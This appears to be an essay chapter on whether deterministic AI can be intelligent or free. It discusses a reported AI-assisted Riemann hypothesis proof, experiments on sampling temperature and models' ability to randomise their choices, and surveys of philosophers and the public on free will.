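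The problem concerned prime numbers. An exact rule determines whether a number is prime, yet the gaps between primes look erratic. There are 25 primes up to 100, and a formula estimates how many there are up to any larger number. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some simple ones, all lie on a single line. If true, it puts the tightest possible limit on how far the true count can differ from the estimate.

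According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the number theorist Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude, an AI model made by his employer, Anthropic, had found a proof of the hypothesis. By his own account, Alpöge started in an easier setting, then guided the search to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. Near the end, Claude made a crucial suggestion. Andreas Maier notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no paper came with the announcement. Alpöge posted four pages of explanation and released the proof as about 17 million lines of source code for the proof-checking program Lean, which has a small core that checks every step. The next day, the organisations behind Lean and its mathematics library endorsed the proof.

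Lean checks only whether each step of a proof follows, so it would accept a valid proof produced by rolling dice. Its certificate therefore establishes the theorem, and the evidence of intelligence is the 17 million correct lines, which rolling dice would not produce.

Claude's suggestion was part of the argument, so anyone who thinks that a determined process can never contribute an original step has to explain how a machine made one. A libertarian may fairly object that Alpöge, who may have free will, steered the work, so the proof does not show what Claude could have done alone.

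A truly random event may also have played a part in the proof. Language models usually choose their tokens by random draw, and some computers seed their random number generators from physical noise in the hardware. But with a record of the random numbers Claude drew, and the same inputs and arithmetic, its part of the work could be repeated, and the repeated run would be fully determined. The numbers contain no information about primes. Whatever made the suggestion a good one was in the weights and the text so far, and both were fixed before each draw.

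So a system whose every step is fixed can solve problems that the best human mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years. If intelligence means the capacity to solve problems and reach goals, this refutes the claim that determinism prevents it. It does not refute Abraham, who defines intelligence as free judgement, or anyone who, like Drever, requires awareness of a goal. Abraham can say that Claude produced the proof without intelligence, but he then needs another word for what Claude has and a calculator lacks.

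Understanding is a more serious requirement. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that mathematicians still lacked a complete explanation of the proof that people could follow. Many would say that they will not understand why the hypothesis is true until they have one. Whether Claude understands it is less clear. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief", which means a state that we can interpret as a belief because of how a system behaves. Behaviour can show that a system has quasi-beliefs, but not whether they are real beliefs, unless one thinks that having a belief is just behaving in the right way.

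This is harder to judge in language models than in animals, because language models are trained to reproduce what people write. Imitation is an obvious explanation when a model describes its feelings, but it explains much less of a proof that no person had written before.

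## Experiments that vary a language model's randomness

Claude's part in the Riemann proof would come out the same if it were rerun with the same random numbers, but it might have gone better or worse with more randomness or with none. Engineers can test the effect of randomness by changing a model's temperature and keeping everything else the same. They can also test whether a model can make its own choices random when it has a reason to, which is a different ability.

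### Raising the temperature

In 2024 Matthew Renze and Erhan Guven gave language models multiple-choice problems at temperatures from 0 to 1 and found no effect on accuracy. Some models become much less accurate at higher temperatures. In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026), La Rosa tested thirteen freely downloadable models on MMLU-Pro, a set of questions with ten possible answers each. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six of the models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, while the other seven lost at most 10.

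At a temperature of 1.3, the six fragile models much more often gave no answer, because the text ran on to the length limit or contained nothing the grading software could read, but they did not give more wrong answers. The share of such failures rose by 26 to 78 points. This would make sense if a single bad token can ruin a whole text. Suppose each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being nonsense from which the model never recovers. An answer of 212 tokens, the typical length on GSM8K, would then fail 19 per cent of the time, and one of 398 tokens, the typical length on MMLU-Pro, 33 per cent. When La Rosa raised the temperature of three models further, to 2.0, each one did break down earlier on MMLU-Pro than on GSM8K.

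Dropping the least likely tokens before each draw restored most of the lost accuracy. For each fragile model that La Rosa tested this way, the best of several dropping rules brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at a temperature of 0.7. Training also affected how much accuracy fell. Hermes-3 and Llama-3.1-8B started as the same model, but after different final training, Hermes-3 lost 19 points and Llama lost 38. La Rosa used only 50 questions per test and models of at most 12 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger systems.

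On tasks that allow no errors, a model's accuracy can fall even at temperatures below 1. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) reports a test in which the model Phi-4 had to convert nested expressions into text and back. Its accuracy fell from 35.7 per cent at temperature 0 to 13.9 per cent at temperature 1. Accuracy was lowest on the most deeply nested expressions, where it fell from 34.6 to 12.7 per cent, while on the simplest it stayed between 53 and 63 per cent.

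### Lowering it to zero

Some randomness often helps models that write out long reasoning. In *Beyond Sharpening* (2026), two small models solved more maths problems at temperature 0.6 than with greedy decoding, raising their scores from 61.7 to 73.3 per cent and from 12.7 to 31.5 per cent. With greedy decoding, such models easily start repeating themselves and reach their length limit before finishing. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid these loops.

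A greedy model can get stuck in a loop because repeating a passage tends to make the same continuation likely again. Suppose that each time round, the model gives a 90 per cent probability to repeating the passage. Greedy decoding will repeat it for ever, but a model that samples has a 65 per cent chance of getting out within ten rounds (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>).

*Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results for a model compressed to only two bits per weight. At temperature 0, it looped in 28.8 per cent of its answers and got 60.6 per cent right. At 0.6, it looped in 18 per cent and got 65 per cent right, and its answers were shorter. A smaller model compressed the same way looped in almost every answer and scored about 16 or 17 per cent at both temperatures, so the added randomness did not fix the problem.

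A model can also get out of a loop without randomness. Software can apply a fixed rule that lowers the scores of tokens the text has already used, and training can also remove the problem. In *Beyond Sharpening*, the weaker of the two small models solved 9.4 per cent of a standard set of 500 maths problems with greedy decoding, and 63.4 per cent after 25 steps of further training, still with greedy decoding. The low score had come from a flaw that greedy decoding exposed, and the model did not need randomness to overcome it.

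Where loops are not a problem, one random draw does about as well as greedy decoding. *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports 49 correct answers out of 156 at temperature 0, 50 at both 0.4 and 0.7, and 46 at 1.0. It takes the peak as evidence that some random exploration helps, but the peak is only one answer above the score at temperature 0, and luck alone could easily move such a total by five or six. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) describes a more informative test, in which five models answered 500 maths problems with and without instructions to reason step by step. Sampling at temperature 0.7 changed the benefit of those instructions by −0.2 points (95 per cent interval −1.4 to 1.0).

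### Many tries and a checker

Sampling helps much more when a model can try several times. Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, and a reliable checker, such as Lean for proofs, can recognize a correct solution. The chance that all ten tries fail is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11 per cent, so the model solves the problem about 89 per cent of the time. Ten greedy runs produce the same answer, apart from rounding effects, so they succeed only if the first one does.

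The calculation assumes that the model has a 20 per cent chance of solving this particular problem on each try. A model could also score 20 per cent on a test by always solving the same fifth of the problems and never solving the rest, and then ten tries would solve no more problems than one. Real models fall somewhere between these two cases.

When no checker is available, people often choose the most common of a model's answers. A method called self-consistency does this with the final answers from several chains of reasoning. If each independent try at a yes-or-no question is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote of nine is right 73 per cent of the time. If each try is right only 40 per cent of the time, the vote is right only 27 per cent of the time. Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because wrong answers may differ from one another while the right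 ones agree.

Voting can also correct a weakness of greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word even when that word doesn't begin the most likely answer. Suppose a model opens its answer with "So" 40 per cent of the time, with "We" 30 per cent and with "Each" 30 per cent, and that only the answers opening with "So" are wrong. Greedy decoding always opens with "So" and is always wrong, although 60 per cent of sampled answers would be right.

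A deterministic machine could get all these benefits. It could follow each of the three openings, add up the probabilities and always give the right answer. It could also generate its ten tries using a pseudo-random generator with the seeds 1 to 10, so that every try would be different but fixed in advance. Like the learner choosing between the ring road and the back road, it needs to vary its attempts.

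### Does deterministic inference destroy abilities?

Tanmay Joshi and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that running a language model deterministically "kills" several of its abilities. They mean that a model is really a set of probabilities over many possible answers, and that one greedy answer gives a poor picture of it. They offer five sets of results:

| Test | What they compare with one greedy answer | Example result (greedy, then sampled) |
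|---|---|---|
| Classifying reworded sentences | Majority vote of 10 samples | Claude keeps 79–82% of its original accuracy, then 85–91% |
| Detecting sentiment and sarcasm | Majority vote of 16 samples | Most models gain 8 to 22 points |
| Writing summaries to instructions | Best-scoring of 8 samples | LLaMA-3 succeeds 48%, then 64% of the time |
| Solving reasoning problems | 16 samples, counted right if any is right | LLaMA-3.1-8B scores 62%, then 73% |
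| Refusing harmful requests | 8 samples, counted harmful if any is harmful | LLaMA-3.1-8B gives harmful answers to 6%, then 32% |

Every row compares several attempts with one, so the sampled side would probably win even if sampling had no advantage beyond the number of attempts. To show that randomness matters, Joshi and colleagues would have to compare sixteen random attempts with sixteen varied attempts made without randomness, for instance by wording the question in sixteen ways and decoding each greedily. They plan a comparison with one random sample in the summary experiment, but their results table gives only the greedy answer and the best of eight.

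The scoring also favors sampling. In the summary experiment, Joshi and colleagues pick the best of eight summaries using the same scores that then decide whether it succeeds. One of these scores rewards agreement with a summary that a person wrote in advance, which nobody would have in ordinary use. The reasoning experiment counts a question as solved if any of sixteen answers is right, which assumes a perfect way to identify the right answer.

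There are also doubts about the numbers. A caption to the graph of sentiment and sarcasm results includes the word "Placeholder", and Joshi and colleagues call the values in the reasoning table "simulated" and say the safety figures come from "our simulations". The reasoning figures also do not fit together well. One model gets 67 per cent of questions right with greedy decoding and 82 per cent with sixteen samples, a gain of 15 points. But the samples reportedly contain a right answer for only 31 per cent of the 33 per cent of questions that it gets wrong with greedy decoding, which would account for a gain of about 10 points.

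The paper's argument about safety testing holds without its figures. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of giving a dangerous answer to some request, a greedy test will normally miss it, but someone who samples sixteen answers has a 15 per cent chance of getting at least one. Developers who sell a model that samples should therefore test it with sampling. Neither this argument nor the rest of the paper shows that a model needs chance in order to reason.

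### Four servers

In all these experiments, the software adds the noise and a vote or a checker selects among the results, so the model doesn't have to control its own randomness. This is enough for some kinds of discovery, such as evolutionary search, in which a model suggests changes to a program and a test filters out those that don't work. But someone playing against an opponent who learns has to choose each action with a particular probability, like the warehouse guard who watches the large building three nights in four.

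In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gu, De and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, tested whether language models can produce such odds. They told three Gemini models to act as a security agent that inspects one of four servers, A to D, for each request. The models were to choose each server with equal probability, so that an attacker could not exploit a pattern. Each of the 1,024 requests was separate, so a model could not see its earlier choices.

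An attacker who has watched these choices will attack the server that the agent inspects least. The attack fails only if the agent inspects that server, so its probability of success is 1 minus the smallest of the four inspection frequencies. This is 75 per cent against an agent that chooses evenly, and it was between 96.6 and 99.9 per cent against the Gemini models. Gemini 3.1 Pro inspected C 70 per cent of the time and B 29.7 per cent, and almost never inspected A or D.

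The models could work out that choosing evenly among the options was the best strategy, but they did not do it. They also failed at simpler tasks, such as picking a random number. They tended to pick 7 or 42, and one Qwen3 model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off picked 42 every time it was asked for a number from 1 to 100. The order of a list also affected their choices. The usual favourite was "up" when the options were listed as left, right, up, down and fire, but the favourites were "left" and "right" when the list began with up and down.

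Changing the temperature did not fix this. Gu and colleagues ran Qwen3 models on the number-picking task at temperatures from 0 to 2, and then up to 10. The picks became more even at high temperatures but never passed a statistical test, and at the extreme settings the models often failed to put the number where instructed.

Raising the temperature is a poor way to even out a model's choices. Suppose Gemini 3.1 Pro chose which server to inspect with a single token at temperature 1, with probabilities of 70, 29.7, 0.2 and 0.1 per cent. At temperature 2 these would become about 57, 37, 3 and 2 per cent, and an attacker who targeted the least inspected server would still succeed about 98 per cent of the time. At temperature 10 that server would get 17 per cent, still short of the 25 per cent an even choice would give, and the rest of the text would be gibberish. Models that reason at length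 may also settle on an answer during the reasoning, in which case noise at the last step comes too late.

The final stage of training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and answer well, may make the problem worse. Gu and colleagues looked at the probabilities two models gave each digit when asked to pick one from 0 to 9. Before final training, both models gave every digit between 5 and 14 per cent. Afterwards, Qwen3-8B gave 66 per cent to a single digit and OLMo3-7B gave 69 per cent to the digit 3. This evidence covers only two models, but the result is plausible because training that rewards the best answer does nothing to keep a model's choices evenly spread.

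### Supplying the missing randomness

The same models could not produce randomness themselves, but they could use random numbers supplied to them to make choices with the required probabilities. In one test, Gu and colleagues gave a model a random number (0.639 to three decimal places) and asked it to pick one of seven colours. It divided the interval from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, found that the number lay in the fifth and answered "purple", the fifth colour on the list. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters did this well enough to pass a statistical test. Those with at least 8 billion could also turn such numbers into samples from a bell curve.

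Running code helped the models only if the code started from a different seed each time. They wrote short programs that called a standard random-number function, but the system that ran the programs appeared to restart from the same state for every request, so the results hardly varied. Gemini 3.0 Pro chose properly once it was told to take the seed from the clock. Models that had to invent their own seeds favoured certain seeds, just as they had favoured certain numbers.

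When a model could see all its earlier picks from a list of digits, it chose each digit fairly evenly but tended to avoid its most recent choices. People make a similar mistake when they make up coin tosses. Gu and colleagues recommend giving models a separate random-number tool that keeps track of its state between requests.

Other researchers have tried to use the model's own text as a source of randomness. Kou Misaki and Takuya Akiba proposed String Seed of Thought, in which a model writes a random-looking string and then uses it to make its choice. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) found in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* that these strings are not very random. One model kept starting its strings with the same eight characters, and another used only 29 of the 95 characters available.

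Their own method, Dual-Seed Comparison, has the model write two strings, shuffle each one and compare them position by position. Each comparison gives 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard computer ordering, and 0 otherwise. For example, comparing "m7" with "KP" gives 1 and then 0, because "m" comes after "K" and "7" comes before "P". If 00, 01, 10 and 11 stand for A, B, C and D, the model chooses C.

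The comparison cancels most of the bias because the model is biased towards the same characters in both strings. If both characters come from the same probability distribution, each is equally likely to be the later one, and the only remaining bias comes from ties, which count as 0. If 5 per cent of comparisons are ties, a 1 comes up 47.5 per cent of the time.

Guo and colleagues tested five models on five kinds of random number, and their method came closest to the target in 24 of the 25 combinations. They also asked a small model to write multiple-choice questions with the right answer placed evenly among four positions:

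| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 3.3% | 20.3% | 63.9% | 12.5% |
| String Seed of Thought | 14.9% | 32.0% | 37.6% | 15.5% |
| Dual-Seed Comparison | 26.2% | 25.0% | 24.7% | 24.1% |

The method still depends on the sampling software for randomness. Guo and colleagues ran the models at temperature 1. At temperature 0, a model given the same request would write the same two strings and make the same choice every time. The method therefore converts noise that the model does not control into probabilities that suit its task. Guo and colleagues warn that someone who knows enough about the prompt or the system could predict the strings, so the method would not protect the four servers from a well-informed attacker.

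### What an experiment on agency would have to measure

The temperature setting, which the operator normally chooses, affects every token in the same way, whatever the model is trying to do. It can change "road" to "lane" as readily as it can change which server the model inspects. A model can also use chance for a purpose, for example by calling a random-number tool and assigning a quarter of the range to each of four servers. It then has control over when to use chance, what the odds should be and what each result will mean. Raising the temperature adds noise but gives the model no more control over these choices. An experiment on agency would therefore have to measure how well a model fits its randomness to its goals, not how much its answers vary.

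One such experiment could give a model the four servers and a random-number tool, without telling it when to use the tool. In some rounds the attacker would learn from the model's choices, and in others it would always attack the same server. A model in control of its randomness should choose evenly among the servers in the first case and inspect the threatened server every time in the second. It should also detect when the attacker changes. Some of the rats that had faced a strong computer opponent failed a similar test by continuing to choose almost at random after a simple pattern had begun to earn rewards.

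The experimenters could then make one server three times as valuable as each of the others. The best odds would be 70 per cent for that server and 10 per cent for each of the rest. Any single attack would then cause an average loss of 0.9, counting an ordinary server as 1. The model's odds should move towards these figures, but they should not change when the experimenters rename the servers, list them in a different order or slightly change the temperature, since none of these gives the model a reason to choose differently.

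Finally, the experiment would need a comparison that separates the effect of the amount of randomness from the effect of its timing. A second copy of the model could play the same games with its choices randomised to the same extent as the first copy's, but in rounds picked without regard to what the attacker was doing. If the first copy did better, its advantage would come from being random at the right times, whereas equal results would mean that its decisions about when to be random had made no difference.

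## Surveys of philosophers and the public

Whether we should call a model's control over its randomness free will depends partly on what people mean by the term, so even a good experiment on how well the model controls it would not be enough to decide. Researchers have surveyed both philosophers and the public about their views on free will.

### Philosophers

In autumn 2020 the organisers of the PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 philosophers to answer questions on most areas of their subject. The list covered university departments around the world, though outside the main English-speaking countries it included only philosophers who publish in English. About 23 per cent, or 1,785 people, completed the survey. On free will they could choose compatibilism, libertarianism or no free will, and the figures count everyone who accepted a view or leaned towards it. PhilPeople, the website that hosts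 the results, also compares the answers with those from a similar group of leading departments in 2009:

| View | All respondents, 2020 | Leading departments, 2009 | Leading departments, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatibilism | 59.2% | 59.1% | 62.8% |
| Libertarianism | 18.8% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| No free will | 11.2% | 12.2% | 10.0% |

Another 11.4 per cent of all respondents in 2020 gave a different answer.

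Most philosophers who answered therefore reject the idea that determinism alone would stop a machine from being free. They may still think machines lack free will for another reason, such as having no feelings or goals of their own. More than three quarters of those invited did not complete the survey, so the true shares could differ somewhat.

### The public on determinism

In 2006 Eddy Nahmias, Stephen Morris, Thomas Nadelhoffer and Jason Turner published studies in which students read about determined worlds. In one story, a supercomputer uses all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world to predict, twenty years before a man called Jeremy is born, that he will rob a bank at a particular time, and he does. Seventy-six per cent of the students said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will.

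Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe obtained the opposite result in 2007. They described a universe in which past events completely cause everything that happens, including people's decisions. When they asked whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent of students said no. Other students read about a man in the same universe who kills his wife and children to be with his secretary, and 72 per cent of them said he was fully morally responsible.

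Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at the murderer distorted the second group's answers. But *Forget the Folk* (2019) cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies which concluded that emotion may have little effect on such judgements. Another possibility is that people think about a man's motives when they read a story about him, but about the chain of causes when they are asked about a whole universe.

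Nahmias and Dylan Murray proposed in 2010 that many people who deny free will in a determined world have misunderstood the story. These people think that determinism *bypasses* the mind, so that a person would do the same thing whatever they believed or wanted, which is closer to fatalism. Other people make the opposite mistake, assuming that the person in the story could have chosen differently even if everything beforehand had been exactly the same. Researchers call this error intrusion, and it makes people look like compatibilists when they may not be.

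Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, replies that bypassing is what people really believe about determinism, not a mistake about the story, and that researchers should not keep rewriting their stories until the answers look sensible. He argues that if a survey found that some people held a strange belief about abortion, it would have measured their view accurately. He also reports that people say a person's actions in a determined universe would not depend on that person's beliefs and values, but a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. They also think a person in such a universe could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist it.

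If Knobe is right, people easily accept the idea of a deterministic machine that works properly, but they doubt that human choice could work like that.

Commenting on Knobe's post, the psychologist Sam Murray offers another explanation, that people who have not studied philosophy may have no concept of determinism at all. He bases this on a study he ran with two colleagues, in which a fair number of people agreed both that a character would do something "no matter what" and that there was a slight chance the character would choose otherwise. Knobe replies that people have conflicting intuitions, as philosophers do, but have not spent decades trying to resolve them.

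### Testing whether people understood

Carstensen (2021), in *Freedom and Chance*, tried to address these misunderstandings by checking how people had read each story. In the first of two studies, 158 people recruited online each read about two imaginary universes. In one, the past completely caused everything. The other was either one in which the past did *not* completely cause what happened or one in which everything was "a matter of probabilities". Someone in each universe decided to have French fries or to get married, and the text explained what would happen if time went back to just before the decision. In the universe of probabilities, the man who chose fries would sometimes choose salad instead, much as Alice's choice about lying varies in van Inwagen's story.

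A second study of 132 people, many of them scientists, used shorter stories that began by saying that people "are not puppets". These are the shares who said that free will was possible, first among everyone and then among those whose answers showed no sign of misunderstanding:

| Universe | Study 1, everyone | Study 1, after checks | Study 2, everyone | Study 2, after checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
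| Determined | 32% | 42% | 40% | 34% |
| Not completely caused by the past | 89% | 89% | 87% | 89% |
| A matter of probabilities | 62% | 91% | 67% | 62% |

Carstensen concludes that ordinary people think free will is incompatible with determinism but compatible with chance. The evidence supports the first claim fairly well, since in every comparison participants were much less likely to attribute free will to people in the determined universe. But that claim describes a majority view at most. In the first study, 42 per cent of those who passed the checks thought that people in the determined universe could have free will.

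The checks also removed many participants. About half of those in the first study seemed to think that beliefs and desires had no effect in the determined universe, although the story said that they did. Only 50 of 158 answers about that universe were kept. Gunnar Björnsson and Derk Pereboom have suggested that such people may only mean that beliefs are not the *ultimate* source of what a person does. If so, the checks excluded some people who really do think determinism rules out free will, and their true share is higher than Carstensen found.

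The second half of the conclusion is weaker. In the first study, mentioning probabilities made people less willing to allow free will, but this effect disappeared among those who passed the checks. In the second study it remained, and 89 per cent of those who passed allowed free will in the partly open universe, but only 62 per cent did in the universe of probabilities. Philosophers would call both universes indeterministic, and the two descriptions differ mainly in whether they mention chance. Perhaps some people want the future to be open but object when told that chance settles it, which is roughly the worry behind the luck objection.

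The second study also compared dualists, who believe that the mind is separate from the body, with physicalists, who believe that everything is physical. Physicalists were less likely to allow free will in the determined universe, but they were also more likely to think that beliefs had no effect there. Once Carstensen removed people who had misread the story, the difference disappeared. In 2025 he and three colleagues published an article titled "Dualists and physicalists agree, free will is incompatible with determinism". But only 58 answers about the determined universe remained in the second study, so a modest difference between the groups could have gone unnoticed.

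Most people may not have determinism in mind when they think about free will. *Free will beliefs are better predicted by dualism than determinism beliefs*, a 2019 survey of 1,800 people in the United States and Singapore, found that belief in free will was more closely associated with belief in a non-physical mind than with views about determinism. Vonasch, Baumeister and Mele (2019) interpret the connection differently in *Ordinary People Think Free Will Is a Lack of Constraint*. In their five experiments with 1,596 people, telling participants that someone had no soul made them attribute less free will to that person, but only because it made them doubt that the person could make conscious decisions. Vonasch and his co-authors conclude that by free will people mean conscious choice without constraint, and nothing metaphysical.

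### The public on machines

Björnsson and Shepherd (2020), in *Determinism and attributions of consciousness*, asked people about a humanoid machine that behaves almost exactly like a human being and fits easily into society. Some read that its mechanisms were deterministic, so that the same inputs would produce the same behaviour each time. Others read that they were indeterministic, so that the same inputs could produce different behaviour. In the last of three studies, 152 people then rated how far they agreed with several statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree):

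| Statement | Deterministic machine | Indeterministic machine |
|---|---|---|
| It has free will | 1.96 | 3.38 |
| It deliberates and makes choices | 2.33 | 4.06 |
| Its wants and beliefs explain what it does | 2.54 | 3.66 |
| It is morally responsible for what it does | 2.23 | 3.50 |
| It is conscious | 3.08 | 3.71 |

Indeterminism made the machine seem more like an agent in every respect. But the indeterministic machine's average rating for free will stayed below the neutral point of 4, so people did not on the whole think it was free.

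It is unclear whether true chance made the difference. A language model that gets a new seed for each request also fits the second description, if the seed isn't counted as an input. The first description may also have sounded like a machine that never learns, and people may have marked it down for being rigid. But a determined machine with a memory would respond differently to a repeated question, because it would remember being asked before.

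Björnsson and Shepherd also told people either that scientists could predict and steer the machine or that they could not. This difference had a smaller effect on ratings of free will and no significant effect on ratings of consciousness.

Nahmias, Allen and Loveall looked at consciousness instead of determinism. They describe an earlier study in which Joshua Shepherd told people about Sal, a robot that finds a wallet and either keeps it or returns it. People tended to judge Sal free and responsible if they had read that robots like Sal were conscious, and tended not to if they had read that such robots were not.

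In the first of two studies in Nahmias, Allen and Loveall's *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, 324 students read about either robots that could pass for human or humans doing the same things. One robot apologises for spilling water, another frees a dog's trapped paw and another hesitates between two breakfast cereals. The students rated the robots lower than the humans on free will, reasoning, emotion and moral responsibility. The ratings did not depend on whether the robots had learned from experience or been programmed with all the necessary knowledge.

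In the second study, 278 students read either that such robots really felt pain and emotions or that they only appeared to. The students who read about conscious robots gave them slightly higher ratings for free will, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance. The two groups' ratings for reasoning and for understanding other minds did not differ significantly.

Participants seemed to give the conscious robots higher ratings for free will because they thought these robots could feel emotions. Nahmias and colleagues explain this by linking free will to caring and caring to feeling, much as the two Sharif philosophers would. The link is plausible, but the effect was small, and the conscious robots did not get significantly higher ratings for moral responsibility, although Shepherd's result suggests they would.

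List mentions a 2024 survey by A. M. Astobiza on whether people believe machines have minds and free will, and says public opinion on free will in machines seems broadly negative.

### Do people separate intelligence from free will?

None of these robot studies measured how intelligent people thought a machine was. The closest measures are ratings of reasoning and deliberation, and the results conflict. In the second study of students, telling people that a robot was conscious changed their ratings of its free will but left their ratings of its reasoning about the same, which suggests that people treat free will and reasoning as separate. In Björnsson and Shepherd's study, telling people that a machine was deterministic lowered their ratings of its deliberation by 1.7 points and of its free will by 1.4 points.

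The second result may reflect how people understand the word "deliberate" more than what they think about intelligence. Deliberating and making choices sound like exercises of free will, whereas solving a problem does not. Everyone in the study had also read that the machine could do almost everything people do, so their low ratings did not mean they thought it performed badly. Knobe's respondents accepted that a determined computer's output would depend on its data and code, so they evidently saw nothing odd in a determined machine doing its job.

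A clearer test would be to ask the same people whether a real, named machine is intelligent and whether it has free will. No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this for a language model while varying whether its answers were fixed, pseudo-random or settled by quantum events. Such a survey could use the three copies of the van's route planner almost unchanged. If people attributed more free will to the quantum copy than to the pseudo-random one but rated them equally intelligent, ordinary usage would treat the two qualities as separate and link only free will to an open future.

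### What a majority can settle

Surveys are good evidence about what words mean, because words mean what people use them to mean. This matters because each side in the debate claims to defend the ordinary idea of free will. Carstensen argues that if most people call a determined choice unfree once they understand determinism, compatibilists need to explain why they call it free.

Compatibilists can answer that people also learn the phrase from examples, such as signing a contract willingly instead of at gunpoint. Someone may apply it correctly to thousands of cases and still have a mistaken theory of what those cases have in common. Most people once called whales fish, and biologists showed they were wrong by finding that whales breathe air and suckle their young. Philosophers would similarly need to show whether signing the contract is free because the signer is responsive to reasons or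 because the future is open.

A survey cannot establish whether the future is open, which is a question for physicists, or whether an open future would give anyone more control. If every respondent said that the quantum route planner was freer than the pseudo-random one, we would know how they use the word "free", but not whether the quantum planner had any more control over the van. Surveys of philosophers have the same limits. Philosophers' answers carry more weight than a student's first reaction, because most of them have met the arguments, but a view held by 59 per cent of them can still be wrong.
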